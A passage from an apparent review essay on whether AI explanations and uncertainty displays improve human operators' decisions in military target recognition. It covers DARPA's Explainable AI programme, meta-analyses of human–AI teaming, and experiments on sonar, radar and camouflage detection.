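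The RAND report also recommends combining cameras, radar and radio signals, because an enemy then has to deceive all of them. But a decoy can imitate a target's radar and heat signatures as well as its shape. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes cheap Russian drones with a lens that makes them look like armed Shahed drones on radar. Adding a heater to the inflatable launcher would make the infrared camera less useful.

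Maurin, who runs a company that makes decoys, calls the effect on automated classifiers a proposal, not an observed result. He adds that a system trained on confirmed decoys can learn to recognise them. An explanation might then help, because a map comparing "decoy" with "launcher" could direct the operator to a seam in the fabric or a missing cable. An explanation of the recogniser's label cannot show that difference until the recogniser has learned it.

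## How can one tell whether an explanation improved a decision?

An accurate explanation of why a model labelled a decoy "tank" won't stop an operator from accepting the label. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation that misdescribes the model's reasoning may still help if it lets a person check the answer. Tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning therefore can't show whether it improves decisions. To find out, researchers have to give explanations to people and count how many of their decisions are correct.

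### The comparisons a study needs

A study needs to measure how well people do alone, how well the model does alone, how well people do with the model's advice, and how well they do with the same advice plus an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two. Everything else, including the cases and any confidence score, should stay the same.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows why a study of explanations should also measure accuracy with advice alone. Participants answered difficult questions alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0%, then 49.8%, then 48.8%. Comparing only the first and third results would suggest that the explanation raised accuracy by almost 12 points, when all of that gain came from the advice. This design may underrate explanations,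 though, because participants had already responded to the advice before they saw the explanation. Randomly assigning people to separate groups avoids that problem but takes more participants.

The accuracy of people using an explained model should also be compared with that of the model alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with an explained model, but the model alone was 87.0% accurate, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Researchers use the term "complementary performance" when a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. An armed force may insist on a human decision for legal or moral reasons even without complementary performance, but it should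 then know how much accuracy it loses.

A study also needs enough wrong recommendations to test whether participants catch them. If a model is right 90% of the time, a participant who sees 50 cases gets only about five chances to catch an error. Experimenters can add more errors, but then participants who distrust the model will be right more often than they would be in real use.

### Trust, reliance, understanding, accuracy and time

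An explanation can improve one of stated trust, reliance, understanding, accuracy or time and leave the others unchanged or worse. Stated trust is how much people say they trust the model, and reliance is how they act on its advice. Understanding is how well they can predict or describe the model's behaviour. Accuracy is how often their final decisions are right, and time is how long those decisions take.

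People also misjudge their own understanding. In *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), 455 people interpreted heat maps of image classifications. Their accuracy averaged 51.4% and their confidence 73%. Ratings of usefulness can mislead too. When Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge beer reviews, 70% of those who saw expert-written explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence score. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

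Reliance on a model is hard to measure because someone who agrees with it may have reached the same answer independently. In a master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) had people judge whether news items were true, once before seeing an AI's advice and once after. When the advice was wrong, about 61% of final answers agreed with it, whether or not the screen highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. That figure includes people who had made the same mistake on their own, so Yao also tracked who changed their answer.

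*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a person who first forms an opinion and then sees advice:

accuracy = p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR

Here p_H and p_AI are the accuracies of the person and the AI when each works alone. HR is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and FAR is how often the person switches when only the person was right. The formula assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that people who agree with the AI keep their answer.

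Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time and a recogniser 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 63, only the recogniser in 27, only the operator in 7, and neither in 3. If the operator accepts the recogniser's answer in 60% of the cases where only the recogniser is right (HR = 0.6) and 40% of the cases where only the operator is right (FAR = 0.4), the operator ends up right in 63 + 16.2 + 4.2 = 83.4 cases. In this model, an explanation can change the result only in the 34 cases where one is right and the other wrong.

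### One hundred recommendations

Suppose a recogniser makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. With explanations, acceptance rises to 99% and 95%. Rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the correct answer, so the average results are:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
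| Right recommendations accepted | 85.5 | 89.1 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 | 9.5 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 2 | 0.5 |
| Correct decisions | 87.5 | 89.6 |

With explanations, the operator's accuracy rises by 2.1 points, but the operator catches only one in twenty wrong recommendations, down from one in five. Researchers who measured only accuracy would miss this decline and judge the explanations a success. Accepting every recommendation without looking would have given 90 correct decisions, slightly more than the operator made with explanations.

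Whether the explanations helped also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose every recommendation is "yes, this vehicle is hostile". Accepting a wrong one may lead to an attack on civilians, while rejecting a right one lets a hostile vehicle go. If each error counts as one unit of harm, explanations cut the total from 12.5 to 10.4. If a wrongful acceptance counts as five units instead, they raise the total from 44.5 to 48.4. The explanations prevent 3.6 wrongful rejections and cause 1.5 wrongful acceptances, so they do net harm once a wrongful acceptance is more than 3.6 / 1.5 = 2.4 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. An experiment can measure how many errors of each kind occur, but someone has to decide how harmful each kind is.

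Whether explanations help also depends on the recogniser's accuracy. If it were right only 60% of the time, as might happen in unfamiliar terrain, and the operator's acceptance rates stayed the same, explanations would lower the number of correct decisions from 65 to 61.4 per 100. At these acceptance rates, explanations raise the operator's accuracy only when the recogniser is right more than about 79% of the time.

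### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses it to treat a person and a classifier as two detectors working together. In *Beyond AI advice*, accepting right advice counts as a hit, and accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm. The two standard measures are:

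d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct recommendations that the person accepts, and F is the share of incorrect ones they accept. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero if the person accepts correct and incorrect recommendations equally often, and rises as they get better at telling them apart. Response bias, c, is negative if the person tends to accept recommendations whether or not they are correct, and positive if the person tends to reject them.

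In the example, explanations lower d′ from 0.80 to 0.68, which means the operator becomes slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. They also move c from −1.24 to −1.99, which means the operator becomes much more willing to accept advice of either kind. Accuracy rises only because most of the advice is good.

A bias towards acceptance isn't always a fault. *Beyond AI advice* finds that it helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate. The best policy is to accept a recommendation when:

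P(evidence if right) / P(evidence if wrong) > (share wrong / share right) × (cost of accepting a wrong one / cost of rejecting a right one)

With 10 wrong recommendations, 90 right ones and equally harmful errors, the right-hand side is 1/9. The operator should then reject a recommendation only if what is on the screen is more than nine times as likely when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. If accepting a wrong recommendation is nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the right-hand side becomes 1, and the operator should reject whenever what is on the screen is even slightly more likely when the recommendation is wrong. A commander can shift this threshold with an instruction or by telling operators how often the recogniser is right. An explanation is more useful if it improves operators' ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones (d′), because instructions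 alone are unlikely to do that.

Fok and Weld criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it counts accepting a wrong answer from the AI as a failure, even if nobody could have spotted the error. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld would instead judge people by whether they follow the AI when it can be expected to outperform them.

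### What the experiments found

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers and chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had something to add. The workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and the rest saw those plus an explanation, either highlighted text or, for the logic questions, a short written argument.

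On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted reached 88%. People with the AI's help were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations added no significant benefit on any of them. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as in the example of 100 recommendations.

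On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may therefore have learned to rely on it less. The researchers also tried explaining the runner-up answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

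Later work with language models has found a similar pattern. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people followed an AI more often when it gave explanations, largely because they accepted more of its wrong predictions, while their accuracy hardly changed.

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments by converting them to a common scale. The three below use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If people's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

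*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) isolates the effect of explanations most directly, using 33 studies of classification tasks. People given advice with explanations did much better than people with no help (by 0.52 standard deviations), but only slightly better than people given advice alone (by 0.09). If one standard deviation is again taken as 10 percentage points, 0.09 is less than one percentage point.

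Even that estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with the highest risk, which had faults such as dropping many participants from the analysis. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimates were 0.11 for methods that score the parts of an input, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

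*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with an AI to people and AI working alone, using 370 results from 106 experiments. People with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and explanations made no significant difference. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers used AI agents to review 420 newer papers on generative AI and found much the same overall pattern.

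| Review | Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 |
| | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI against person alone | 0.53 |
| | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.35 |
| Haag | Person with explained AI against person alone | 0.52 |
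| | Person with explained AI against person with AI advice | 0.09 |

The 2026 review found that AI help improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI gave explanations. But those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways, and a comparison with unaided people can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered more in the 2024 review. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Two of the three tasks in one set of experiments, which all used the same design, show this contrast. On bird photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro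 and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. An operator who can't read a radar image may be closer to the people judging hotel reviews, with little knowledge to check an explanation against.

### Making an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld offer a reason for these disappointing results. They argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person check the answer, and that most explanations instead describe what influenced the model. They classified 29 results from published experiments. In all five where the explanation let people check the answer, the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the remaining 24 they did not, and in the other three they did so even without explanations. The results fit the argument closely, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after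 the results were known, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. One type of explanation highlighted the AI's route, so people could check it by eye. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Another type listed the route in words, such as "left, up, right", which took more effort to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so explanations should reduce over-reliance most when the maze is hard, the explanation is easy to follow, and a correct answer earns a larger reward.

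Even a highlighted route through a maze allows only a partial check. Fok and Weld note that if the route passes through a wall, the AI's reason is wrong, but its chosen exit may still be right because another route may lead there. A heat map of a vehicle usually allows less of a check, because a real gun barrel in the highlighted area doesn't prove that the vehicle is a tank.

The best evidence that heat maps can nevertheless help comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. Factory workers at Siemens looked for defects in 200 images of electronic products, and 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The researchers randomly gave some participants only the AI's score and others the same score with a heat map. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy on normal and abnormal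 images, and d′ is a rough value calculated from the group averages:

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| d′ | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

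The workers improved in every respect and took no longer to decide. Their average was slightly above the AI's 95.6%. Measuring what the heat maps added didn't require a group without AI, and the study had none. The result fits the argument about checking, because the map showed workers where a defect might be, and they could compare that spot with a picture of a faultless product.

The radiologists' gain was less clear-cut. They followed more of the right advice but overruled less of the wrong advice, so much of their improvement came from accepting advice more often. They still found 90.4% of lesions, and improved by raising fewer false alarms. A heat map for target recognition may work more like the factory's if the operator has a clear image and a reliable reference picture, and less well if the image is hard to interpret.

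People may also need practice to learn which explanations to believe. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but not this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both, they tended to do better (0.30), but the estimate was uncertain (−0.18 to 0.48).

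None of those studies tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Bansal and colleagues gave everyone immediate feedback, and their explanations still gave no benefit beyond the confidence score. Operators in the field may not learn what a vehicle was for days, if ever, so they would probably have to practice with feedback in training, on images whose correct labels are known.

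## What did DARPA's Explainable AI program find?

The studies of Bayesian teaching and poisoned classifiers described earlier were part of Explainable AI (XAI), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2017 to 2021. It funded new explanation methods and experiments on whether they helped people. About 12,700 people took part in the experiments.

### The plan and what became of it

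David Gunning, the programme's first manager, presented the plan to prospective researchers in August 2016. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) listed questions that users of machine-learning systems could not answer, such as "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" The explanations were for people who depend on a system's output, not for the engineers who build the system.

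The programme studied two problem areas, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, an analyst searches large amounts of video, images and text for something of interest, such as two trucks being loaded, and decides which of the system's detections to report. In autonomy, an operator sends drones on missions, reviews explanations of what they did, and decides which tasks to give them next. Target recognition mostly belongs to data analytics.

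Gunning expected to fund 8 to 12 developer teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and DARPA chose eleven. According to Gunning and Aha, five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. A separate psychology team studied what makes a good explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. The evaluation plan compared a system with full explanations, the same system with partial explanations or none, and a conventional system that could not produce explanations. The measures covered users' satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust.

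For the first 18 months, the developers tested their systems on problems they chose themselves. All the teams were then supposed to work on common problems set by the evaluator, and Gunning hoped that some of these might become an open international competition. The managers dropped the common problems because they decided they would learn more from a variety of approaches and subjects. Letting the teams work on different problems was a reasonable way to develop new methods, but it made the results hard to compare. If one team's explanations add five points in a guessing game and another's add ten in a driving simulator, the difference may come from the explanations, the tasks or the participants.

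The Naval Research Laboratory scored the design of each team's user study, including its task, participants and analysis. A high score meant that the study was a sound test, whether or not the explanations had helped.

DARPA also wanted the psychology team to build a computational model that would predict how effective an explanation would be. Engineers could have used it to discard weak designs before testing them on people. The team could not build one. It reviewed the research in Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, and instead produced a descriptive model, in which an explanation changes the user's understanding of the system, which then affects the user's performance and trust. This model helped the evaluators decide what to measure, but it could not predict the results.

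### Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

The programme began by assuming that accurate models are hard to explain. Gunning's 2016 chart put deep learning at the accurate but opaque end, and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, at the other. He labelled the chart "notional" because it contained no measurements.

By the end, the managers had evidence that explanation techniques could sometimes make a model more accurate. One of Turek's examples is Guided Zoom, a method from the team led by the University of California, Berkeley. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that when a classifier's top choice is wrong, the right answer is often among its next few. Its classifier ranked the right breed first for 86.9% of dog photographs and in the top five for 98.9%.

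Guided Zoom therefore takes a closer look at the leading candidates. It makes a heat map for each one and cuts out a patch of the image around the map's highest point. Another network, trained on patches from images that the classifier had labelled correctly, estimates how well the patch fits the candidate. The software then blacks out that area and repeats the process twice to find the next most important patches. Each candidate's final score is:

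score = 0.4p + 0.3e₀ + 0.2e₁ + 0.1e₂

Here p is the classifier's original probability for the candidate, and e₀, e₁ and e₂ are the patch network's probabilities for the three patches. Suppose the classifier has to choose between two similar aircraft:

| Candidate | p | e₀ | e₁ | e₂ | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Aircraft B | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

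The classifier alone would choose A, but its patches are a poor match for A, so Guided Zoom chooses B.

Turek reports that the method raised accuracy on 100 aircraft variants from 87.5% to 88.9%. Bargal and colleagues put the improved accuracy at 89.1%. On their roughly 3,000 test images, the 1.4-point gain Turek reports means about 42 more correct labels. A more advanced classifier, which already examined several parts of each aircraft, improved from 89.9% to 90.7%.

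This is only weak evidence against the trade-off. The original classifier is no easier to understand than before, and the system now contains another opaque network. Some of the gain may come simply from giving that network a close-up view. No people took part in the experiment, so it cannot show whether the heat maps would help anyone make a decision.

The method checks whether the patches resemble those that led to correct labels in training. Turek says this confirms that the classifier is looking in the correct places, but if the classifier had recognised tanks by the mud around them, the patch network would learn that mud is good evidence for a tank.

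### What the managers concluded about users

According to Turek's summary of the user studies, people prefer systems that explain their decisions. Explanations improve performance only when a task is hard enough for people to need them, and they help more when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases. But the effort of interpreting them can make performance worse. Turek gives no effect sizes for these conclusions.

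The program's evidence includes three studies by SRI International, a research institute that led one of the teams. All three used a model that answers written questions about everyday photographs.

In Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019), *Can You Explain That?*, the model secretly picked one of five similar photographs, and a player asked it questions to work out which one. Its answers were sometimes wrong, so the player had to decide which to believe. The researchers recruited 69 online workers, who played 1,469 games. Apart from a control group that never saw explanations, the players alternated between sessions with and without them:

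| Type of explanation | Games won without it | Games won with it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| The model's answers to five related questions | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Both | 63.3% | 69.0% |
| All three groups | 64.3% | 69.3% |

The heat maps alone made no statistically significant difference. The related answers helped most, perhaps because players could check them against one another. For example, if a model's answers are that a street has five people in it and that the street is empty, at least one answer must be wrong.

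Another version of the game gives better evidence that people want explanations. About 60 people competed in teams for cash prizes and lost points for each explanation they used. They used explanations in 61% of the first half of the games and 91% of the second half. They won 47% of the games in which they used explanations and 28% of the others, but they chose when to use them, so the explanations may not have caused the difference.

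In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), Alipour, Schulze and colleagues asked 90 people to predict whether a model would correctly answer a question about an image. Explanations significantly improved these predictions only when the model was wrong. The statistical test compared 10,513 predictions from groups of just 15 people. Because one person's predictions are likely to resemble each other, the result is less certain than it would be with 10,513 independent predictions.

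People who saw every type of explanation did no better than those who saw fewer. Interviews suggested that the amount of information overwhelmed some people and that conflicting explanations confused others. When the model was wrong, people who rated the explanations as more helpful made worse predictions. A designer who asks users which explanations they like could therefore choose the most misleading ones.

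### A truck with a convincing heat map

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) gives an example similar to target recognition. The model was asked what kind of truck was in a photograph and answered "pickup", but the truck was a dump truck. The heat map highlighted the truck, which would make the wrong answer look well founded.

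The researchers compared the model's heat maps with records of where people look when they answer the same questions. The average rank correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. People tended to trust the model when the map highlighted the relevant object, but in general the map did this about equally well whether the model was right or wrong.

The researchers then added an "error map". They trained another model to predict when the original one would fail, and used Grad-CAM to highlight the parts of the image behind that prediction. They also tried two new kinds of heat map. One used the part of the model whose maps differed most between right and wrong answers, and the other imitated where people look. The table shows how often online workers correctly predicted whether the model would be right:

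| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64.0% | 49.3% | 57.2% |
| Original heat map | 63.2% | 49.6% | 56.9% |
| Heat map chosen to reveal errors, with error map | 59.5% | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| Heat map imitating people, with error map | 65.2% | 55.1% | 60.1% |

The paper's summary describes a 30% improvement, but the overall gain in this table is about three percentage points. That gain also depends on the model's error rate, which was about 50%. If the same rates held for a recogniser that was right 90% of the time, people without explanations would predict correctly in 62.5% of cases. The heat map chosen to reveal errors, with its error map, would lower this to 59.6%, while the other pair would raise it to 64.2%.

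The model that predicted failures was about 70% accurate, which was better than the people who saw the maps made from it. A plain warning that the answer was probably wrong might have helped them more than the maps, but the study didn't test one.

In both prediction studies, people made their judgement without seeing the model's answer, whereas an operator normally sees the label "tank" and can compare it with the picture. This difference may partly explain why explanations helped most with the model's errors in these studies but led people to accept more wrong advice in many of the experiments in the previous section. The guessing game is closer to an operator's situation, because players saw the answers with or without explanations.

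### The psychology team's objections

The core members of the psychology team were Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and Clancey, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. After the programme ended, these four and two colleagues criticised the usual ways of testing AI systems in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2022). DARPA funded the paper, which doesn't single out the agency's programme, although much of the criticism applies to it.

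Hoffman and colleagues object that too many evaluations use only workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and that researchers tend to simplify the work until little of its real context remains. These researchers test many hypotheses at once, which requires hundreds of participants, and may treat a statistically significant result as proof that a system is useful. Hoffman and colleagues want experienced operators to help design the system and to test it on realistic work. In an interview they cite, one man said he wouldn't use an AI system if he couldn't understand how it worked within ten attempts.

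They propose instead a series of small studies, each with a limited question. They cite a redesigned workstation for AWACS, an aircraft that carries an air-defence radar. Eighteen operators had only about five hours to learn the new displays, after hundreds of hours with the old ones, yet they performed notably better than in earlier records. Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *"Minimum Necessary Rigor" in empirically evaluating human–AI work systems*, likewise argue that testing a prototype should not require a long series of large experiments.

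The criticism of participants and tasks is persuasive, and others share it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommends observing and interviewing practitioners to learn how they work, and notes that AI developers repeatedly relearn that skipping this step causes problems.

The case for small studies is weaker. Hoffman and colleagues write that if ten participants show no clear gain, something is very wrong with the design. But even if each person worked both with and without explanations, a study of ten would reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or larger. Haag's review found that adding explanations to advice had an average benefit of 0.09 standard deviations. Hoffman and colleagues could reasonably reply that a benefit too small to notice among ten people isn't worth buying.

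That reply doesn't work for harm, because even a small rise in wrongful strikes would matter a great deal. Suppose ten operators each judge 50 targets, and the recogniser is wrong about 10% of them. The operators would see about 50 wrong labels in total. If explanations raised the share they accepted from 80% to 90%, they would make five more mistakes, which could easily be due to chance. The AWACS study also had no concurrent group using the old displays, and it tested a general redesign rather than explanations.

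A small study with operators could show whether an explanation suits their work or causes obvious problems. Ruling out a modest rise in the errors operators accept would require a larger study with many more wrong labels.

### From online workers to operators

About 10,800 of the programme's 12,700 participants (85%) took part without supervision, often through sites such as Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided the other 1,900 through the experiments in person or by video call. These supervised participants weren't necessarily trained operators, and the totals don't show how many participants were analysts, drone pilots or other specialists. Gunning and Aha wrote in 2019 that the programme planned to have drone operators and analysts evaluate one team's system, which explains the decisions of an AI that flies a simulated drone.

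Some of the findings probably still apply to operators. If a heat map looks almost the same whether the model is right or wrong, a trained analyst can't use its position to tell which. Too many explanations, or conflicting ones, could also distract an analyst, although practice might reduce the problem.

The online results can't show whether explanations would help operators more or less than they helped online workers, or not at all. An experienced imagery analyst may recognise a dump truck without help, so the explanation might add little. The same analyst might also notice that a highlighted "barrel" is a pole, and so get more from the explanation than an online worker would. Operators use a system for months and learn how it behaves, while most of these participants used one briefly. Operators also face time pressure and consequences that a guessing game doesn't have.

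## Do explanations help people recognise targets?

The most direct test comes from underwater mine hunting, where an operator must decide whether an object in a sonar image is a mine or something harmless, such as a rock. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (Richard et al., 2024) describes a French experiment in which operators classified synthetic aperture sonar images unaided, with a recogniser, and with a recogniser and heat maps. The heat maps did not improve classification and made the operators slower, but half of them saw some use in the maps.

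In *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, the same team measured the probability of classification, the probability of false alarm and how long operators took. The findings match those of the 2024 paper almost word for word. The two papers may well describe the same tests, so the second shouldn't count as a replication.

Explanations don't always slow people down. *CX-ToM* (2021) reports that, among 150 students, response times did not differ significantly between those who had explanations of an image classifier and those who had none.

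The mine hunters' result is fairly typical, though. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments with heat maps, including one on sonar images of mines. Of the 47 that compared heat maps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. The total exceeds 47 because some experiments had several results. Benefits were more common when people had to judge the AI, for example by spotting a bias, than when they had to classify the image themselves. Medical specialists usually classified images no better with heat maps.

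Müller's counts don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the experiments reported a statistical analysis. Only six used specialists in the subject of the images.

### Camouflaged objects

*From Transparency to Agency*, Hogue's University of Oklahoma dissertation, compared two systems that help people find camouflaged objects. MURDOC had interactive explanations, and FACE served as a baseline. Each of the 150 participants used one of the systems for a series of detection tasks, then completed assessments of their understanding and trust. Those who used MURDOC felt more engaged, but they didn't understand their system significantly better and trusted it only modestly more.

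Hogue found that participants understood the system well but were only moderately willing to rely on it. He calls this an "understanding–trust gap" and argues that transparency alone doesn't produce well-judged trust. The experiment is a weak test of that argument because participants already understood the systems well, which left little room for explanations to improve their understanding. Understanding didn't significantly improve, so it is unclear from the results whether better understanding would have increased trust. Moderate trust may also have been appropriate. Participants' higher engagement isn't evidence that they found more objects.

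As a remedy, Hogue proposes letting people choose which part of an image to search and how sensitive the detector should be. Unlike an explanation, a more sensitive setting might reveal an object the detector had missed. Hogue built a prototype and left its evaluation to future work.

More control can also cause problems. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), 24 people used interactive explanations to identify birds. They reached relevant information quickly and could explore the model further, but the controls brought new difficulties. The paper recommends a carefully chosen default view and limits on what users can change, which would suit an operator with little time to adjust a display.

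### Showing doubt instead of reasons

A display can also show how uncertain a label is without explaining the label. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested this for the US Army in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. They used virtual reality to imitate an augmented-reality headset, which overlays information on what the wearer sees. Thirty-six soldiers took part, and the researchers analysed data from 29, excluding those who felt unwell, performed very poorly or seemed drowsy.

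In each trial, a figure in uniform walked towards the participant along a street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was friendly or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. The pattern was either one side's design or a mixture of both.

In all three conditions, a box surrounded the figure. In two of them, a simulated recogniser also estimated the probability that the figure was an enemy. One display showed the estimate as a bar and the other as a row of ten dots, so an estimate of 75% filled three-quarters of the bar or eight dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate and less uncertain as the figure approached.

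Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, though they had expected both to reduce errors and the dots to work best. When the pattern was a 51-to-49 mixture, participants were wrong 48% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They may have answered too early to benefit from the estimate. The average response took 3.3 seconds, in which someone walking at 1.8 metres a second would cover only about six metres.

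The overall error rate hides a possible danger. For figures with a pure pattern, these are the estimated shares of each answer that were wrong:

| Starting distance and answer | Box only | Box and bar | Box and dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres, "enemy" | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 50 metres, "friendly" | 34% | 27% | 28% |
| 75 metres, "enemy" | 18% | 39% | 33% |
| 75 metres, "friendly" | 38% | 39% | 37% |

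A wrong "enemy" answer means the participant mistook a friendly soldier for an enemy. With only the box, participants were cautious about saying "enemy" and were usually right when they did. With the bar or dots, they were no longer cautious when the figures were more distant. Gardony and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants trusted the recogniser more when the figure was hard to see.

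The increase in wrong "enemy" answers is uncertain. The 95% range was 6% to 34% with the box alone and 20% to 47% with the dots. These ranges overlap, and the researchers didn't directly compare the displays at that distance. But an army would need to rule out such an increase before giving soldiers the display with dots.

The experiment had no condition with explanations, so it can't show whether they would have worked better. Müller's review includes studies that added heat maps to a confidence score. Some found a benefit, some found none, and one found harm in some conditions. In an experiment by Cau and colleagues, heat maps made people agree more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones, the opposite of what a designer would want.

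### Boxes on radar images

Marking where to look is an older idea than explaining a label. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces had no evidence that they had destroyed any mobile Scud launchers, and the Air Force later tested whether software could help crews find such launchers in SAR images. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes an experiment with 12 volunteers from an air base. None had used radar operationally, but nine had taken part in earlier experiments with SAR images.

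Every image contained a launcher, a truck that resembled it and a communications van. The participants had to click on the launcher. They saw each of 180 images twice, once without boxes and once with boxes around the four spots that a detection program rated most target-like. They could switch the boxes off and didn't have to choose a boxed object.

Participants found the launcher in 79% of the images and took about 5.5 seconds, with or without the boxes. Only their confidence changed, rising from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale with the boxes. At the most cluttered site, confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8, while accuracy went from 63% to 62%.

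See and colleagues then separated the images by what the boxes had marked. The table gives the percentage of launchers found:

| Boxes | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
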